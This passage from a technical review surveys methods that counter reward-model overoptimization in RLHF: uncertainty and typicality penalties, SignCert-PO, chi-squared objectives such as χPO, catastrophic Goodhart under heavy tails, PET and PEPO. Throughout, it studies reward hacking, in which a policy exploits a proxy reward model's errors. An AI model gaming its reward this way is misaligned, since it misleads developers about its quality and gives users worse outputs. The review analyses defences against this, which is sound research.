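Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from the scores of a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, and tested best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500. Without a penalty, gold reward began to fall at large n. Both penalties reduced the decline, and combining the method with an ensemble helped further.

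A penalty of two standard deviations would not be a valid uncertainty quantifier even if the distribution were exactly correct. It would be too small for about 2.3% of responses, or roughly 280 out of 12,500, and best-of-n sampling tends to select from those. If the errors were independent, the penalty would have to be about 4.5 standard deviations to cover all 12,500 responses at once with 95% probability.

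A quantile reward model predicts several points of the reward distribution, such as the level that 10% of ratings fall below, and a cautious developer can optimize that low level. This accounts for disagreement among raters, which is different from a shortage of data. Suppose half the raters give a response 1 point and half give it 5, while everyone gives a second response 2 points. The first has the higher mean, 3, but its tenth percentile is 1, so the cautious rule picks the second, however many ratings there are. For a response unlike anything in the data, the predicted quantiles are extrapolations. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), Lou and colleagues (2025) modeled both kinds of uncertainty, combining outputs that represent label noise with an ensemble that represents missing data, and improved both the reward models' benchmark scores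 and the policies trained on them.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts an exploration method from reinforcement learning. A "curious" agent earns a bonus in situations where a prediction network makes large errors, because large errors suggest that the situation is new. The paper turns this bonus into a penalty, called caution.

1. Freeze the reward model and take the output of its tenth layer as a target for each response.
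2. Have the language model answer a set of training questions, and train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target for those answers.
3. For each new response, measure the squared distance between the predictor's output and the target, and subtract a multiple of it from the reward model's score.

The predictor needs no labels. It takes about as much computation as the reward model, so adding it roughly doubles the computation needed for scoring.

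They tested caution with best-of-n sampling from the open model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on grade-school math (GSM8K), harder math (MATH-500) and difficult reasoning tasks from several fields (BigBench-Hard). The gold reward was whether the answer was correct, which avoids the weaknesses of a simulated gold model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training questions. Each table cell gives the best accuracy at any n from 1 to 512, then the accuracy at n = 512.

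| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 points. Using the best n for the reward model alone would have given 79.3%, so the gain over ideal early stopping was 1.8 points. This gain is small, but it did not require finding the best n.

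The penalty-only column shows results for a rule that ignores the reward model's score and picks the response whose features the predictor reproduces best. This rule scored only 0.8 points below the combined method on GSM8K at n = 512 and beat it on both other benchmarks. Ordinary sampling is the case n = 1, so the language model's unaided accuracy on BigBench-Hard was at most about 17.3%. Picking the most typical response reached 22.1%, so being typical was evidence of being correct. Much of the benefit therefore came from imitating the language model's usual behavior, and the reward model's score lowered accuracy on the harder problems.

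Formatting explains part of this. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final answer on a marked line. On easy problems, most responses reach the right number, but some omit the marker. Yu, Wu and Block acknowledge that the penalty alone filters out such responses. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a wrong, unmarked answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a correct, marked answer rose from 976th to first.

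The best setting also relied heavily on the typicality penalty. On GSM8K at n = 512, accuracy was 71.2% with the reward model alone (weight 0), 76.0% at weight 0.4, 81.0% at 0.8, and 79.8% with the penalty alone (weight 1). If the two weights add up to one, the best setting counted the penalty four times as heavily as the reward model's score.

Caution and the theory's penalty measure different things. The predictor learns from the language model's own responses, which Yu, Wu and Block use as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. If labelers supplied a hundred times as many comparisons on the same kinds of responses, the theory's penalty would shrink about tenfold, but caution would not shrink in any predictable way. Caution behaves more like a KL penalty that distinguishes between responses. Its classical counterpart is the rule of picking the most frequent action in the data,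 which works well when the data come mostly from good actions.

A more accurate predictor did not help either. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the error of simpler ones but gave lower accuracy at n = 512 (78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82%). The researchers' explanation is that a very good predictor also reproduces the features of unusual responses, so its error no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones.

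### The theorem behind caution

Yu, Wu and Block also proved that caution beats ordinary best-of-n sampling in a simplified setting. Their assumptions are strong:

- Each response to a prompt is a vector drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero.
- The true reward is linear and depends only on directions within a small subspace V.
- The learned reward is also linear and exactly right within V, but can be wrong in every other direction.
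- The target is a sufficiently wide random network, either linear or with one hidden layer, and the predictor trains only on data inside V until it matches the target there.
- The penalty is proportional to the size of the learned reward's spurious weights, those outside V.

Training on data inside V does not change the predictor's behavior in other directions, so its error on a response is roughly proportional to the response's distance from V. That distance also limits the learned reward's error, so with a large enough weight, the penalty is a valid uncertainty quantifier and the standard argument for pessimism applies.

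Suppose there is one useful direction and one spurious one, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward weights them equally. Ordinary best-of-n sampling then gets 71% of the best available reward. Its average shortfall is about 0.9 at n = 512 and 1.4 at a million samples. The pessimistic rule's average shortfall is at most about 0.8 for any n, because the uncertainty of the best response does not depend on how many others the developer samples. The proof also requires the useful and spurious directions to be uncorrelated across responses, as they are here, although the theorem's statement omits this condition.

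The experiments do not meet the theorem's central assumption, which is that the predictor never trains on anything outside V while the candidate responses vary in every direction. In the experiments, the predictor trains on responses from the same language model that supplies the candidates. If the theorem's linear predictor trained on such responses, it would match the target everywhere, and the penalty would vanish. Real predictors do not fit perfectly, and their errors stay larger on rare responses, but the proof does not cover that effect.

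The proof also uses random target networks, which worked much worse than the reward model's own features. At their best setting, they reached 74.9% at n = 512, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features. The theorem shows that a prediction error can be a valid penalty in principle, but it doesn't cover the better-performing version.

### Discounting fragile updates

SignCert-PO, the single-model method that Ono and colleagues compared with ensembles, gives less weight to a response if a small change to the reward model's final layer would reverse the response's training update. The training algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage, A, by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score. Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

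Let h be the response's last-layer features and h̄ the group's average features. Changing the final layer's weights by a vector δ changes the advantage by δ·(h − h̄), so the smallest change that can reverse its sign has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. This moves the advantage toward zero by ε‖h − h̄‖, and past zero if Δ is smaller than ε. With ε = 0.3, a response with an advantage of 0.5 and a feature distance of 1 keeps an advantage of 0.2. A response with an advantage of 2 and a feature distance of 10 ends up at −1, so training makes it less likely even though it scored far above average.

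This is a lower bound on the advantage for above-average responses, as pessimism requires, but an upper bound for below-average ones. A response with an advantage of −2 and a feature distance of 10 gets an adjusted advantage of +1, so training makes an unusual, low-scoring response more probable. Pessimism as the theory defines it would lower the advantage further. The three-step proof fails because it requires every adjusted score to be no higher than the true one.

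The uncertainty estimate also doesn't account for how much training data covers each direction in weight space. The method allows equal changes to the weights in every direction, whether labelers tested that direction 10,000 times or once. It sets ε so that a fixed share of each batch, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, falls below the threshold and has its advantage reversed. That share would be the same even for a perfect reward model. Ono and colleagues show that using the Bradley–Terry matrix to set the allowed change in each direction makes Δ the number of standard deviations between the advantage and zero. This requires the reward model's training data, which developers often lack when they use someone else's model.

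Ono and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training and with their own implementation of AdvPO. The table shows the percentage of responses that a gold model preferred to a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Three-model ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
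| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. A method not shown in the table, which limits training to responses the data support, reached 78.3% in the second row's setting. AdvPO clearly beat ordinary training in four settings, tied in one and lost in one, so the last-layer penalty helps less reliably than its original tests suggest. SignCert-PO took almost no extra time per step, while AdvPO took about 45% longer with the smallest policy.

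The 39-point gain in the first row mostly reflects how far ordinary training had collapsed by the end. At their best points during training, the ordinary policy won 55.8% of comparisons and SignCert-PO won 62.1%, so the advantage over ideal early stopping was about six points. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings using the gold model's scores on the evaluation prompts, and a developer training on human preferences would not have those scores. With a very weak KL penalty, gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

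## Can the training objective be made conservative instead of the reward?

A developer can leave the reward model alone and change what training maximizes, so that the policy gains little from responses the data barely support. The change with the strongest theoretical support replaces the usual KL penalty with a χ² (chi-squared) penalty, which limits how much the reward model's errors can distort the policy. This guarantee requires the labeled responses to come from the reference policy. In experiments, the χ² penalty helps most when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak.

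### Is the KL penalty a form of pessimism?

The KL penalty is pessimistic only in a weak sense. It penalizes the policy equally for moving away from the reference policy, whether labelers compared the new responses 10,000 times or never. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) treats such "proximal" methods as a trivial special case of methods that penalize uncertainty.

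The penalty is also too small for rare responses, because it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a response once in a billion tries and the trained policy gives it once in a hundred. If the reward model overrates that response by 100 points, the error adds only about 0.003 points to the model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, so no ordinary test would reveal it. The policy gains one point of proxy reward by giving the response 1% of the time, while the KL penalty with β = 1 is only 0.15.

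The KL penalty shows the same weakness in experiments. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) reports several cases in which the learned reward and the true reward moved in opposite directions during KL-penalized training. The two moved together when the policy could choose only actions the dataset supports.

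### When rare responses have enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty fails completely if the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed. Rewards are heavy-tailed if the probability that a response scores above t shrinks more slowly, as t grows, than every exponential e⁻ᵃᵗ, however small a > 0 is. In that case, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as you like.

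To construct such a policy, start from the reference policy and raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, scaling them all up by the same factor. Each of these responses is worth more than t, so the average score rises by at least about c. The cost is approximately

KL = (c/t) · log [(c/t) / F(t)]

which is less than (c/t) · log [1/F(t)]. With a heavy tail, log [1/F(t)] grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls toward zero as t rises. With an exponential tail it grows as fast as t, and the cost stays near c.

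The table shows the results for c = 5. In every row, the average score rises by about 7.5 points with the power-law tail, F(t) = 1/t³, and by about 5 points with the exponential tail, F(t) = e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL, exponential tail | KL, power-law tail | χ², power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 4.8 | 0.49 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5.0 | 0.07 | 25,000 |
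| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 5.0 | 0.0001 | 25 million |

If the gold reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference policy can't earn much more gold reward than the reference policy. All of the gain then comes from reward-model error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The last column shows the χ² divergence, defined below, which grows as the KL divergence vanishes.

Selection without a KL penalty can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold, and the reward model's errors are independent of the gold reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, nearly all the responses that pass do so because of a large error, so their average gold reward returns to that of the reference policy.

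Training may not produce one of these policies, because other policies can also score well on the penalized objective. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the KL divergence and the proxy reward both grow. A developer can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward, but a cap distorts tasks where extreme outcomes matter, such as trading stocks.

They also state that if the error and the gold reward are independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, the best penalized policy's gold reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This can fail for exponential tails. Suppose the error has the tail e⁻ˣ and the gold reward has the tail e⁻²ˣ. As β falls toward 1, the average error grows without limit, but the average gold reward rises only from 0.5 to 1.

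It also matters whether the reward model's error is independent of the gold reward. Suppose the gold reward has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the gold reward lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. As selection becomes stricter, nearly all the selected responses have gold rewards between −1 and 1, and their average gold reward approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0.) The error averages zero at every level of gold reward, so an unbiased reward model isn't enough to prevent this. Liu and colleagues consider finding the conditions under which optimizing a proxy stays safe to be among the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF.

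### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

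Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for token strings that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring string they found was only about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average, and the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A policy that gave this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model.

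The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. If they are, heavy tails can't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that errors depend on the gold reward, since features that raise the error may also make a response worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models could have had heavier tails than the open ones.

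### A penalty that matches the error

The χ² divergence uses the ratio of the two policies' probabilities instead of its logarithm. It equals C − 1, where C is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy π. The coverage coefficient in the theory of pessimism is the largest value of this ratio, so C is a milder version of it.

C controls how far an accurate reward model can mislead a policy. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. The average error on π's responses equals the reference policy's average of (π/π₀) × error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

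average error under π ≤ ε · √C

In the example of the once-in-a-billion response, C is about 100,000, so the error can grow by a factor of about 316 even though the KL divergence is only 0.15.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore propose maximizing

average proxy reward − β · C

We can check that this is pessimistic. The proxy overrates the chosen policy by at most ε√C, and the penalty subtracts βC. The difference, ε√C − βC, is never more than ε²/4β, whatever policy the learner chooses. The rest of the argument follows the three-step proof for bandits, and the shortfall from any other policy with coefficient C* is at most

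ε√C* + βC* + ε²/4β

With β = ε/√C*, this equals 2.25 · ε√C*. The learned policy's own coverage no longer appears in the expression, and it is also absent from Jin and colleagues' theorem. Conservative Q-learning works in nearly the same way because it lowers a policy's average estimate in proportion to the χ² divergence.

An example adapted from Huang and colleagues compares the two penalties. Half of the time, a reference policy gives an answer worth 0.5. It also gives two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, once in 2,000 tries each. Its remaining answers are worth 0. No labeler has seen either rare answer, and the reward model swaps their values. With β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time and earns 0.02. The χ²-penalized policy gives it 0.35% of the time and earns 0.50, while the reference policy earns 0.25. A stronger KL penalty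 would fix most of the problem, with a best result of about 0.47 near β = 0.15. The χ² penalty earns about 0.50 for any β between 0.03 and 0.12, so it is much less sensitive to the choice of β.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues turned the idea into χPO, which changes one line of DPO. DPO uses β · log z as the reward of a response, where z = π/π₀. χPO instead uses β · (z + log z) and clips the difference between the two responses' rewards. The z term comes from the χ² penalty. The log z term is needed because a policy under a pure χ² penalty can give some responses zero probability, and the reward formula then fails for them.

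The guarantee rests on three assumptions. The reference policy must have generated the labeled responses, the language model must be able to represent the best penalized policy, and the implied rewards must stay within a range V. With high probability, the shortfall from any policy is then at most of order

V · e²ᴿ · √(C* · log(number of candidate policies) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons and R is the range of the true reward. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, because lopsided comparisons carry little information. With R = 5 it is about 22,000, so bringing the bound down to one point would take more than ten billion comparisons. The best β also depends on C*, and Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose it from data. Without that knowledge, the bound grows with C* instead of its square root.

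A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on Reddit summaries, and GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

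The methods are statistically tied at the standard setting in the first row, but χPO loses far less performance than DPO when β or the length of training is poorly chosen. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy than DPO did at the same β.

The assumption about where the data came from matters. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single sample of a bad response can mislead DPO, χPO and similar methods, even when the data cover the good responses well. In the four-response example from Zhu and colleagues, where labelers almost always compared the same pair, a policy trained with a χ² penalty at β = 1 still puts 67% of its probability on the two worst responses. The average reward falls from −0.45 to −0.62, or to −0.74 with the KL penalty. Both penalties measure distance from the reference policy, which in this example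 doesn't indicate what labelers compared.

Huang and colleagues also studied preferences that no reward function can describe, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. They proved that data covering such a policy is no longer enough, because every algorithm has some problem on which its error stays above a fixed constant however much data it gets. An iterative version of χPO can succeed, but the data must also cover a good response to every rival policy.

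### Measuring how good the proxy is

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a different assumption and also derives a χ² penalty. It assumes only that the proxy and gold rewards have a positive correlation ρ on the reference policy's responses, and does not examine why the proxy is wrong.

Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The proxy P then splits into a part that follows the gold reward G and a remainder N, which has variance 1 and no correlation with G:

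P = ρG + √(1 − ρ²) · N

Moving to a policy π can change the average of N by at most √χ², again by Cauchy–Schwarz. Rearranging gives their theorem:

gain in gold reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

The developer chooses the policy that maximizes the bracketed expression. The reference policy scores zero on this expression, so the chosen policy scores at least zero and is never worse than the reference policy in gold reward.

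Suppose ρ = 0.8 and proxy scores are normally distributed. A policy that gives only the top-scoring half of the reference policy's responses has χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.80, so its gold reward rises by at least 0.25 standard deviations. A policy that gives only the top tenth has χ² = 9 and a proxy gain of 1.75, less than the penalty of 1.8, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. With ρ = 0.5, the theorem doesn't guarantee improvement even for the top-half policy.

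This approach can protect against errors the proxy learns from labelers' consistent mistakes, which a penalty for missing data cannot. If careful judges score a random sample of the reference policy's responses, any tendency of the proxy to reward what those judges dislike lowers ρ and strengthens the penalty. The developer needs only that sample, not an error bound for every possible response. But ρ is a single number for all responses, so the penalty can't be lighter where the proxy is reliable.

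Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty with a large reward model as the gold reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They tried several penalty strengths and reported the best median gold reward over five runs.

| Training | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

The χ² penalty gained about 30% more than the KL penalty, but the difference was smaller than the spread of the KL runs. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the gold reward.

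The case for a different penalty is stronger in tasks with many steps. In a simulator of diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Small changes in each dose kept the policy close to the reference policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far out of the healthy range. Penalizing changes in individual actions did not improve on the reference policy, but penalizing changes in how often the policy reached each state-action pair raised the true reward from −72,600 to −47,600, close to the −43,400 of a policy trained on the true reward.

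The divergence in that penalty has no direct formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it by training a second network to distinguish the policy's states from the reference policy's. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that writes one response, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Training the reward model against the policy

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* puts the caution into the reward model and then drops the KL penalty altogether. Its method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimize

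(average score of best-of-n responses − average score of reference responses) + β · prediction loss on the comparisons

Each training step has three parts.

1. Draw n responses to a prompt from a base policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Lower the score of that response relative to responses from a reference policy.
3. Keep the model's predictions of the labelers' choices accurate on a batch of comparisons.

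If labelers compared many similar responses, lowering the score would make the predictions worse, which the third part of the objective penalizes. Lowering a high score based on little data brings no such penalty, so the score falls. This is a practical form of the weighted objective that Zhan and colleagues suggested in place of their confidence set. Training a policy and a reward model against each other is often unstable, because each keeps changing the other's target. Best-of-n sampling avoids much of this instability because it needs no training and already gives the best policy of its kind for the current reward model. The paper places its method in a family of adversarial approaches that includes 2025 work by Gupta and colleagues.

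According to the theorem, best-of-n sampling with the fine-tuned reward does about as well as it would with any other reward model, provided the data cover the policy the other model would produce. The theorem assumes the usual conditions, including realizability. On Reddit summaries, fine-tuning raised the win rate of best-of-n responses against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%.

The researchers then trained a policy with PPO on the fine-tuned reward, without any KL penalty. The policy moved far from the reference policy and still wrote good summaries. It generally matched or beat DPO, χPO and a related pessimistic method called RPO. On film reviews from IMDB, where the true reward is available, a policy trained the same way earned a significantly higher reward than the baselines. The theorem does not cover the PPO training, because the reward model was fine-tuned to resist best-of-n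 selection, and PPO can reach responses that best-of-n sampling would almost never draw.

### Favoring what separately trained policies agree on

Barla and colleagues do not assume that the reference policy generated the data. Developers often train small models on answers from larger ones, including proprietary models whose probabilities they can't see. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L equal, disjoint parts and trains one policy on each, using DPO with a slightly more cautious loss. Each policy adds a small set of trainable weights to a shared base model. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, after adjusting for each policy's zero point.

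The developer can't compute this distribution directly, but can sample from it. One member proposes a response, and the procedure accepts it with probability equal to the lowest member's value divided by the proposer's. For example, ignoring the zero points, suppose the proposer gives two responses a probability of 0.3 each, while another member gives the first 0.3 and the second 0.01. The procedure always accepts the first response but accepts the second only 1 time in 30. If the members agree on very little, the procedure needs many proposals to get one accepted response.

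Because the members are trained on different data, their disagreement reflects how much the answer depends on which comparisons labelers happened to make. Coste and colleagues' ensembles varied only the random seed, so they measured this less directly. But every part of the data reflects the same labelers' habits, so the members will agree on those.

The guarantee covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, with no generalization between them. In that setting, the shortfall depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. The proof requires the number of policies, L, to be at least 3.5 · log(prompts × responses² / δ), where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. One prompt with 100 possible responses and δ = 0.05 requires 43 policies. In the experiments, two or three were enough, and adding more with the 7-billion-parameter models made results worse because each policy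 had less data.

Those experiments used a public dataset whose answers came from many models, including GPT-4. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the starting model's, measured at the method's best point in training.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with added imitation of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

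The win rate of ordinary DPO rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. Stopping DPO at its lowest loss on held-out comparisons did not give the best version of the model. The large experiments took the minimum token by token, which is faster than sampling whole responses but is not covered by the proof. PEPO also produces a sampling procedure instead of a single trained model, so it suits only the last stage of training.

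### Does conservative training make later training worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution in one training stage can backfire in the next. They trained the open model Qwen3-14B with DPO at three penalty strengths. They then trained each version further on grade-school math problems, rewarding it with the mean score of three small reward models, and tracked the share of correct answers.

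Their measure of damage divides the proxy reward and accuracy by their starting values, then adds up the amounts by which the proxy reward exceeded accuracy. It rose from 31.1 at β = 0.310 to 43.0 at β = 1.000 and 145.8 at β = 2.379. They attribute this to a strong penalty reducing the variety of the policy's responses, which leaves it fewer ways to improve except by exploiting the reward models.

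The evidence is weak. The perfect rank correlation comes from three points, which would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance below 0.05 is impossible. The penalty in the second stage also grew with β, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages.

The damage measure is unreliable too. Accuracy outgrew the proxy for most of the training, and the gap for the weakest penalty fell as low as −3 million. Dividing by a starting accuracy of zero plus the formula's tiny constant would produce numbers of that size. The measure ignores negative gaps, so these swings do not count against the weakly penalized policy.

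The evidence does not support the proposed mechanism either. Before the second stage, the three policies' outputs were almost equally varied, with entropies of 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in the appendix concludes that variety increases with β, which is the opposite of the claim it is meant to support. The more conservative policies gave responses closer to the reward models' training data, as the usual argument for caution predicts, but the reward models disagreed slightly more about those responses. The second stage used the reward models' mean score as the reward, with no penalty for disagreement, so the experiment did not test a pessimistic reward.

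## How closely do the methods meet the theory's conditions?

No practical defense for language models meets all five conditions of the pessimism theorem. A valid penalty is the hardest condition to meet, because in direct tests a reward model's estimated uncertainty correlates only weakly with its actual errors. A penalty also cannot correct for mistakes that labelers share, a reward model too limited to represent what people want, or data that lack excellent answers. The data do stay fixed within one round of training, but developers who can collect new labels between rounds have a reason to explore.

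| Condition | Ensembles | Single-model penalties | Conservative objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true source of reward produced the labels | Fails if labelers share a mistake | Fails if labelers share a mistake | Same, though Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty can use a sample of careful judgments |
| The penalty covers the error on every response | No, it misses errors common to all members | No proof for ordinary reward models | The χ² penalty needs only a bound on the average error |
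| The model can represent the true reward | Doubtful, and members usually share the same limits | Doubtful, and last-layer methods ignore whatever the features omit | χPO assumes it, Laidlaw and colleagues do not |
| The data cover a good policy | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | Depends on the data, and χPO assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses |
| The data stay fixed | Within a round | Within a round | Within a round, but new data may break χPO's assumption about their source |

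### Do the labels come from the true source of reward?

Jin and colleagues' condition restricts the labels, not the responses, so preference data can satisfy it even when other models wrote the responses. Which model wrote them does affect coverage, because another model's responses may differ from those the policy will give.

The labels fit the theory's conditions less well. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) describe a project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries. The trained model copied the opening sentences of each article. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to time pressure, which led labelers to treat copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. Pessimism would not have helped, because the labels favored copying. Time pressure is hard to avoid because careful labeling is slow. Gleave and Irving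 estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each take more than four years of full-time work.

The way a developer records labels can also distort them. Hahami and colleagues note that a 51% preference and a 99% preference can end up as the same label. If the developer records only the majority's choice, this happens and the reward model learns too large a gap for the nearly tied pair. If each label comes from one randomly chosen person, close pairs receive labels in both directions and the problem mostly disappears. When an AI model supplies the labels, the theorem's guarantee refers to that model's judgments, whether or not people agree with them.

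A process reward model scores reasoning step by step, often by predicting the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. The correct label can therefore depend on the policy that completes the solution. If a strong model succeeds from a given step 80% of the time and a weak one 50%, a reward model trained on the strong model's results overrates the step by 30 percentage points for the weak one. More labels from the strong model would not remove this error. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) measured it on visual math problems and found that when a weak model completed the solutions, the reward model's predictions were too high on average, on both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

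### Does the penalty cover the error on every response?

Gleave and Irving tested directly whether disagreement within an ensemble reveals a reward model's errors, using comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected.

1. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth.
2. They drew new labels from those probabilities and trained an ensemble on a subset of the data.
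3. For each test comparison, they measured the ensemble's error, as the KL divergence between its predicted preference and the true one, and the variance among its members' predictions.
4. They computed the rank correlation between the error and the variance.

The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and rose to at most 0.36 with 42. At 0.36, disagreement accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. If the two were jointly normal after rescaling, about 38% of the comparisons with below-median disagreement would still have above-median error, compared with 50% if disagreement were uninformative. Giving each member a different random half of the data did not help significantly.

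The same reward models were well calibrated on average, so when they gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, people preferred it about 70% of the time. Good average calibration was therefore not enough for the ensemble to reveal which predictions were wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because all started from one pretrained model. They suggested pretraining several, which Eisenstein and colleagues later found to help. The models had at most 1.3 billion parameters and were tested only on summarization, so the exact correlation may not hold for current systems.

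Some later ensembles leave even less room for diversity. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads, each with 2,048 trainable weights, on one frozen 2-billion-parameter model. The whole ensemble takes up 9.34 GB, about the size of one model, instead of roughly 90 GB. But all the heads use the same features, so they cannot disagree about anything those features leave out.

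The broadest recent comparison is *RewardUQ* (2026), which covers four ways of estimating uncertainty: ensembles of small scoring networks, ensembles of LoRA adapters, random dropout in a DPO-trained model, and a Bayesian final layer. The reward models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and were trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. No method was consistently best. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method, and methods that freeze the underlying model did much better when it had already been trained to score responses. Gains tapered off as models grew. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, although its calibration plots show that smaller models were also slightly overconfident in their most confident predictions.

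For the two model sizes that *RewardUQ* examined in detail, the average calibration error was below 0.1 for predicted probabilities and below 0.01 for the upper and lower bounds on them. These results are much weaker than what the theorem requires, because the error measure groups comparisons with similar bounds and checks only each group's average. Suppose the reward model gives 100 responses a lower bound of 30% on their chance of beating an alternative. If the true chance is 40% for 90 of them and 5% for the other ten, the average is 36.5%. The measured error is zero, although the bound is badly wrong for ten responses, and training favors such responses. A lower bound of 0% for every response would also have zero error, so the paper ranks methods by a separate score that rewards confident correct predictions. It did not test any method inside reinforcement learning.

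Developers can calibrate uncertainty on held-out data without trusting the reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts a range for each reward and finds how wide that range must be to contain the recorded reward of each held-out example. It then picks a width that is enough for a chosen share of the examples. With 999 held-out examples and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, it picks the 900th smallest width. If a new response comes from the same source as the held-out examples, its reward falls inside the range at least 90% of the time, even if the reward model is wrong.

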